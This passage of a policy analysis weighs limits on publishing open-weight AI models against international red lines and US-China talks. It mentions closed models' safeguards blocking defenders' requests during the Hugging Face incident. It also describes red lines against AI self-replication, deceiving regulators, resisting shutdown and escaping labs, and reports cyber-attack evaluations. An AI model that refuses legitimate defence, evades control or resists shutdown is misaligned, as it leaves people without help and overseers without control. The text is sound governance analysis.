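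Webster also cautions that asking why China has not restricted open models assumes that it should have done so by now. He compares this to the decades American scholars spent asking when China would become a democracy. Companies may also close their best models for commercial reasons, without a government order. But the question has become less speculative since October, because the ministries have proposed the legal mechanism that a restriction would need. They could tighten the rules for one class of models by withdrawing its automatic licence, without banning open weights in general.

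### Which kind of contestation the rules support

Announcement No. 48 is the best evidence so far against validity contestation, because a government that rejected the very idea of limits on release would not propose bans on exporting certain models or warn about technology reaching malicious organisations. The evidence would be stronger if the ministry had refused to let a company publish a model because of its capabilities. No such refusal is known, and the automatic licence suggests that officials don't expect to refuse often.

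The draft fits applicatory contestation better, since it accepts that some technology should not spread freely but sets the limit in a different place from Western companies. It also resembles what Acharya calls localization, because China has taken a practice familiar from American export policy, including the figure of 10²⁶ calculations, and built it into a catalogue that its ministries have revised several times since 2001. The ministry's spokesperson referred to international practice. In the Western safety frameworks, by contrast, companies write the thresholds and test their own models.

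The announcement also complicates Xi's complaint in July about overstretching national security, because three months later his own government cited national security as a reason to control AI models, solar panels and gene therapy. Each government now decides for itself how far national security extends. Chinese officials can correctly point out that the draft leaves services and open source mostly free, and the United States could say something similar about its exemption for published weights.

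## Red lines that depend on controlling release

An international red line would hold China and the United States to the same limit, whereas now each government decides for itself how far its national security extends. Scientists from both countries have signed proposals for such limits since 2024. Most of the proposed limits would still make sense if anyone could download a strong model. The main exceptions are the limits on weapons of mass destruction and on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which work only if dangerous models are kept from anyone who would misuse them.

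### What the scientists proposed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought senior Chinese and Western researchers together five times since 2023. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines they agreed on in Beijing in March 2024. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. No system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or consistently mislead its makers and regulators about the other four dangers.

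None of the five red lines mentions release, which comes up only in the part on enforcement. There the scientists ask governments to register the largest models and training runs, so that governments have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The scientists also want to stop the most dangerous technologies from spreading "while ensuring broad access to the benefits of AI technologies".

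By their 2026 meeting in London, the scientists were more worried about the spread of dangerous abilities. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises their warning that people with minimal technical skill would be able to carry out some state-level cyberattacks within a year, with biological misuse possible soon after. One of their priorities is stronger safeguards on frontier models, but such safeguards would do little for a model whose users can remove them.

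The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) has a wider range of supporters. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two nonprofits, launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security and several leading Chinese academics. Zhipu signed too, under its international name, Z.ai.

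The organisers endorse no specific red lines but give ten examples. One mentions release and would prohibit the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". They say the ban should cover at least mass social-engineering attacks that novices could run, fully autonomous attacks on hardened infrastructure, and finding and exploiting unknown flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

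No test described so far puts a published Chinese model clearly over that line. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack, but nobody was defending the network. GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks, but the organisers' wording covers only flaws that defenders don't yet know about. A red line written this way would not cover one of the best-documented dangers of an open model. Because the Call endorses no specific limit, Zhipu didn't break a promise by publishing GLM-5.3.

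Another example would prohibit the "deployment of AI systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". It is unclear whether this covers publishing weights. A developer that only posts files for others to run could argue that it hasn't deployed anything, so a treaty would have to name publication explicitly.

### The end-2026 deadline

The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers' own timetable was more modest. States would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February and define a fuller set at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite treaty negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them, so even on schedule, the year would have ended without a treaty to enforce.

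With less than four weeks left, neither outcome appears close. The organisers report other progress, including six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty. They say the same six areas of risk came up every time. Participants agreed less on the limits. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) states that the red lines it lists had notable support at one such meeting but not full consensus.

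Governments also have other priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN collected before the Geneva dialogue. Most other groups put safety first. The United States is a harder obstacle, because President Trump told the General Assembly in September that it rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He rejected global regulation again on 19 November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

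### Where governments would enforce each limit

A government can enforce a limit when a company trains a model, when it releases the model, or when someone uses it. Other limits bind governments themselves. The table sorts the scientists' examples this way, although several could go in more than one row.

| Point of enforcement | Examples | What open weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Self-replication without human approval; deceiving regulators; systems nobody can shut down | Nothing for the original training run |
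| Release | Cyberoffensive agents; systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction | One developer that publishes can defeat the limit for everyone |
| Use | Posing as a human; child abuse material; mass manipulation | The ban remains, but the developer can no longer enforce it |
| State conduct | AI control of nuclear launches; autonomous weapons; mass surveillance | Little, as far as the state's own promise goes |

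Limits on training apply before there are any weights to publish, so they work the same way whether a company later sells its model or gives it away. A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and few companies can afford one, so an inspector knows roughly where to look. But people who download a model can train it further, which takes far less computing and can happen anywhere. An inspector who approved the original run would not know if someone later trained the model to copy itself onto other machines.

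A ban on release depends on every capable country taking part. Suppose ten countries have companies able to build a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and nine of them forbid publishing it. If a company in the tenth publishes one, people in all ten countries can download it, and no government can recall the copies. The nine have gained only the time it took the tenth to catch up. A single violation usually does less damage in arms control, because a state that breaks a ban on nuclear tests makes itself more dangerous but doesn't give everyone else a bomb.

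Laws on how models are used still apply when someone downloads a model, because they prohibit acts such as fraud regardless of the tool. But the developer can't block requests to downloaded copies or report suspicious users, so the authorities may learn of a crime only from the harm it does.

This matters most for a small group working on a pathogen in private. It matters less for conduct that is hard to hide, such as a company making its chatbots pose as human customers, which many people witness. Many users of the largest models depend on businesses that host open models, and these businesses could take over some of the developer's role. But a criminal who can make do with a smaller model can avoid hosts.

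Another of the organisers' examples would prohibit developing systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them. They base it on a principle from 2018 that obliges people to shut down any AI system they can no longer control. OpenAI or Anthropic could comply by switching off their own servers, but nobody can switch off every copy of a published model. A strict reading would therefore forbid publishing any model that might one day need to be shut down everywhere. A looser reading would make each user responsible for their own copy, which works for ordinary faults but gives no protection against a user who wants the model to keep running. Nobody could fulfil a duty to withdraw a published model, so any safeguard has to come before publication.

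Open-weight releases have the least effect on promises about state conduct. A government can keep AI out of its nuclear launch procedures no matter which models are online. Open weights may help an armed group build autonomous weapons, but such a group would not be party to the promise anyway.

### What withholding weights buys

The value of restraint depends on how soon someone else publishes an equivalent model. Suppose a closed model acquires a dangerous ability in month 0, and open models lag by L months. The closed developer keeps its weights private and immediately warns the people who need to prepare. Software companies take six months to repair the most exposed systems. Health ministries take 24 months to develop a vaccine and train hospitals. (These periods are only illustrations.)

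If L is 4, an open model has the ability in month 4, and software stays exposed for two months until the repairs are finished. If L is 12, the repairs are finished six months before the open model arrives. The health ministries are too late in both cases, by 20 months if L is 4 and by 12 months if L is 12.

If the follower also has a release threshold and keeps its model private, the date depends on the next developer willing to publish. The table assumes this developer is six months behind the follower.

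| Who withholds the weights | L = 4: weights public | L = 4: months exposed, software / health | L = 12: weights public | L = 12: months exposed, software / health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 0 | 6 / 24 | Month 0 | 6 / 24 |
| Closed developer only | Month 4 | 2 / 20 | Month 12 | 0 / 12 |
| Closed developer and follower | Month 10 | 0 / 14 | Month 18 | 0 / 6 |
| Every capable developer | No date while all comply | 0 / 0 if this lasts 24 months | No date while all comply | 0 / 0 if this lasts 24 months |

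For hacking, the column for L = 4 is closer to the present situation, since the UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months. Restraint by closed developers alone can therefore give software companies much of the time they need, but it hardly helps against pathogens. This protection ends after month L, when attackers can get the same ability elsewhere even if closed developers still withhold their weights.

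The third row matters for negotiations because if only Chinese developers adopted a threshold, American ones might take their place. By Raschka's count, the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one, so a threshold adopted only in China would gain only about that much time. The gap could differ for hacking or biology, but an agreement that bound only China would probably not hold for long.

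L also depends partly on what closed developers do. If followers train on the outputs of closed models, selling access to a dangerous model may shorten the lag. Theft of the weights could eliminate it. The lag helps defenders only if they know they need to prepare. If L is four months and a developer keeps the new ability secret for the first three, defenders have one month left.

### Designing a limit

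The simplest design is a shared capability threshold, meaning an ability that no published model may have. Governments would have to define it in absolute terms, whereas Moonshot's promise to stay behind closed models and the top-ten ranking in Announcement No. 48 are both relative.

At a November panel in Wuzhen, Liu Dayiheng, who leads Alibaba's Qwen language models, objected to grading models by ability (China Youth Daily, *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来*, 2026). He thinks people may be underestimating today's models, since better training methods could in a few years bring out abilities already latent in published weights. He prefers laws and industry standards to grading.

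Liu is probably right that tests can miss latent abilities. But that means regulators may underestimate a model, which is a reason to set the threshold lower, particularly because, as he told the panel, nobody can take back an open model.

Chinese companies would have the stronger objection that the same rule would burden them more. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their best weights private and would give up almost nothing. Zhipu would lose the ability to release its weights openly, which its product director says it needs to win American customers' trust. Amazon and Nvidia, which also publish models, could make a similar complaint.

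#### Testing before release

A threshold is of little use unless someone tests for it, and the scientists at IDAIS put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that a model will not cross a red line. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later IDAIS meeting in Venice, specifies that developers should show this to their own country's authorities. The scientists also suggest making access to markets conditional on meeting global standards. That would give an open developer a commercial reason to comply only if it wants to sell something in those markets.

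On the Wuzhen panel, John Higgins, who chairs an international AI governance association, proposed common tests and certificates valid across borders, according to Guangming Online's *人工智能乌镇对话* (2026). Such a scheme would still require an open model to pass the tests with its refusals removed, and two countries to trust each other's results.

Small developers could fairly object to the expense of testing. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the extensive testing requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic favour. Limiting the requirements to very capable models would help, because few small firms train them. Security agencies might object to letting a foreign institute examine a model they consider strategically valuable. Some governments would also lack the staff to evaluate models. Asia Society's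 *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that unless agencies can evaluate models and define thresholds, even leaders who want to cooperate will end up with "a channel rather than a process".

#### Removing dangerous data

Developers could instead leave certain knowledge out of a model, so that there is less to withhold. This suits biology better than hacking, where Moonshot's data cuts had a limited effect. Knowing how to make a virus more dangerous may depend more on specialised data than hacking does.

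More than 100 researchers have endorsed a plan to protect biological data in roughly the way hospitals protect health records, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). The plan would restrict only the narrow band of data that materially increases the potential for misuse and leave most of the rest open. Biologists who work with the restricted data might object to the delays, as might the White House, whose Genesis Mission aims to speed up research by training AI on huge scientific datasets.

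Chinese developers may resist data removal less than a ban, since removal lets them keep publishing. Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, told the Wuzhen panel that openness could magnify AI's safety problems and that the company was exploring ways to limit some abilities. Gao said this work was unfinished.

#### Delaying publication

Under a delay rule, a developer would publish its weights only after defenders had used the model for a set period. In the example above, if L is 4 and the follower waits two more months, software companies finish their repairs just in time. A delay would cost Zhipu or Moonshot relatively little, because both already sell some models before publishing the weights.

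Gao would dislike it more. The engineer described time as DeepSeek's real opponent and argued that using secrecy to hold back competitors delays the benefits of AI for everyone. Researchers and poorer users would also have to wait. Biosecurity experts could object that the delay is too short, since a few months are of little use when the defence is a vaccine that takes years.

#### Notice between states

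Governments could also promise to warn each other before a company publishes a very capable model. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has called this a no-surprise rule. It would not stop a release, but a month's notice could give the other country time to protect its hospitals and power stations. It would also be easy to start, since the two governments would not first have to agree on what is too dangerous to publish.

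The objections come mostly from outside the two governments. A company may not want a foreign rival's government to learn its plans. Countries that receive no notice would be exposed to the same model with less time to prepare. A rule between Washington and Beijing would not help a bank in Nairobi, for example, unless the two governments passed the warning on. Intelligence agencies might also use the notice period to attack.

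#### Access in exchange for restraint

The last design addresses the fairness argument. Countries without frontier laboratories would support a release threshold in return for affordable access to closed models, help with cyber defence, and a guarantee that no government could cut them off without a fair procedure. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the organisers of the Global Call cite as a precedent, contains a similar exchange. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology.

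An offer like this would suit governments that rank capacity-building first. It would meet opposition in Washington because the guarantee would limit the power the Commerce Department used in June to cut foreigners off from Fable 5. Closed developers would want someone to pay for access. Recipients might doubt that the guarantee would survive a change of government. It would be more credible if several countries hosted the service, or if recipients could keep the weights of any model below the threshold.

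### The case against restricting weights

Some critics think that any limit on publishing weights would make the world less safe. They can point to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July. According to Roytburg, Clem Delangue told the UN Security Council in September that his team first tried closed American models for its defence, and used GLM-5.2 only after their safeguards blocked the requests. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, also cites GLM-5.2's part in containing the incident.

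Defenders can't predict when they will need a powerful model, and they may not have time to apply for special permission to use one. Restricting release would also prevent independent researchers from examining the weights. If only a few laboratories have powerful models and one of those models gets out of control, there may be nobody outside those laboratories with the tools to respond.

Limits may also come too late to affect criminals. Lawfare interprets a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as an admission that governments can no longer confine AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users. If so, a ban would mostly take those abilities away from people who obey it.

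The critics also object to who would have the power to decide which models are too dangerous. It would mainly be the companies and governments that already have the strongest models, and every model they forbid removes a competitor. Delangue told the Security Council that concentration in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". The American order in June gives both of them reason to worry.

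The argument from defence is strong against a broad ban but weaker against a narrow one. Hugging Face defended itself with GLM-5.2, which a ban limited to models capable of attacking hardened infrastructure would not have covered. Closed developers can also give vetted defenders versions with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic began to do in October, although this helps only the defenders approved in time. The argument hardly applies to pathogens, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and a hospital cannot use a model's knowledge of how to make a virus to repair its patients' immune systems.

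Limits on future hacking abilities could still be useful even though today's abilities have spread, because a threshold would apply to abilities that no open model yet has. But the Five Eyes' warning means that governments have to agree on a limit before open models reach it, and for hacking they may have only months.

The argument about power is harder to answer, because a release threshold would by design leave the most dangerous models with a small group. Governments could reduce the risk of abuse by giving release decisions to a public body with published tests and a right of appeal, and by keeping the list of forbidden abilities short. They could not eliminate the risk, because somebody would still hold models that everyone else may not have. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm avoided. The risk seems worth accepting for a model that could help a novice start an epidemic.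 The case is much less clear for a model that is merely better than its predecessor at finding software flaws, since many defenders would lose a useful tool.

The two sides are sometimes closer than this suggests. A critic of restrictions and a supporter of thresholds could both sign APEC's July statement backing open-source models with strong safeguards, but they would disagree about which safeguards count as strong.

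### The American-Chinese talks

Open weights seemed likely to be on the agenda when Washington and Beijing began planning AI talks. In May 2026, before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, The Daily Signal cited a report that the two sides might discuss attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools. At the summit, the leaders agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. In July, *US-China AI rivalry, part 1* (Li, 2026) listed open-source risks among the subjects of the first round. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also said the two sides needed to address the approach to open-source models.

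The announced results of the US-China talks concern AI incidents and further meetings rather than red lines. On 20 September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that affect national security. They did not discuss chip controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue and described it as part of the two countries' trade consultations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. On 26 September, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for incidents.

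The two states would use the channel to notify each other of events that have already happened. China would presumably report a model that escaped from a laboratory in Shenzhen, but nothing in the announcement would require either side to mention that a company was about to publish a model's weights. Even for incidents, neither government has explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

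In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the CCTV-linked account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) expected the November round of China-US AI talks to cover common standards for classifying and grading risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a greater say for China and other countries in AI governance. The list does not include the release of weights, though shared risk grades could later become the basis for a release threshold.

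Bessent came closer to the subject in a New York speech shortly before the November summit, when he said the dialogue would let both sides exchange their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). That exchange could eventually help the two countries trust each other's tests, but it doesn't commit either to withholding a model that fails, and neither promised to slow down.

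Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, and he calls this one of the trip's main achievements. This red line governs state conduct, and open weights affect that kind of red line least. Asked about competition, Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. He did not suggest a joint limit on publishing such models.

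In a Caixin opinion piece five days later, Gilad Abiri argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, since an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
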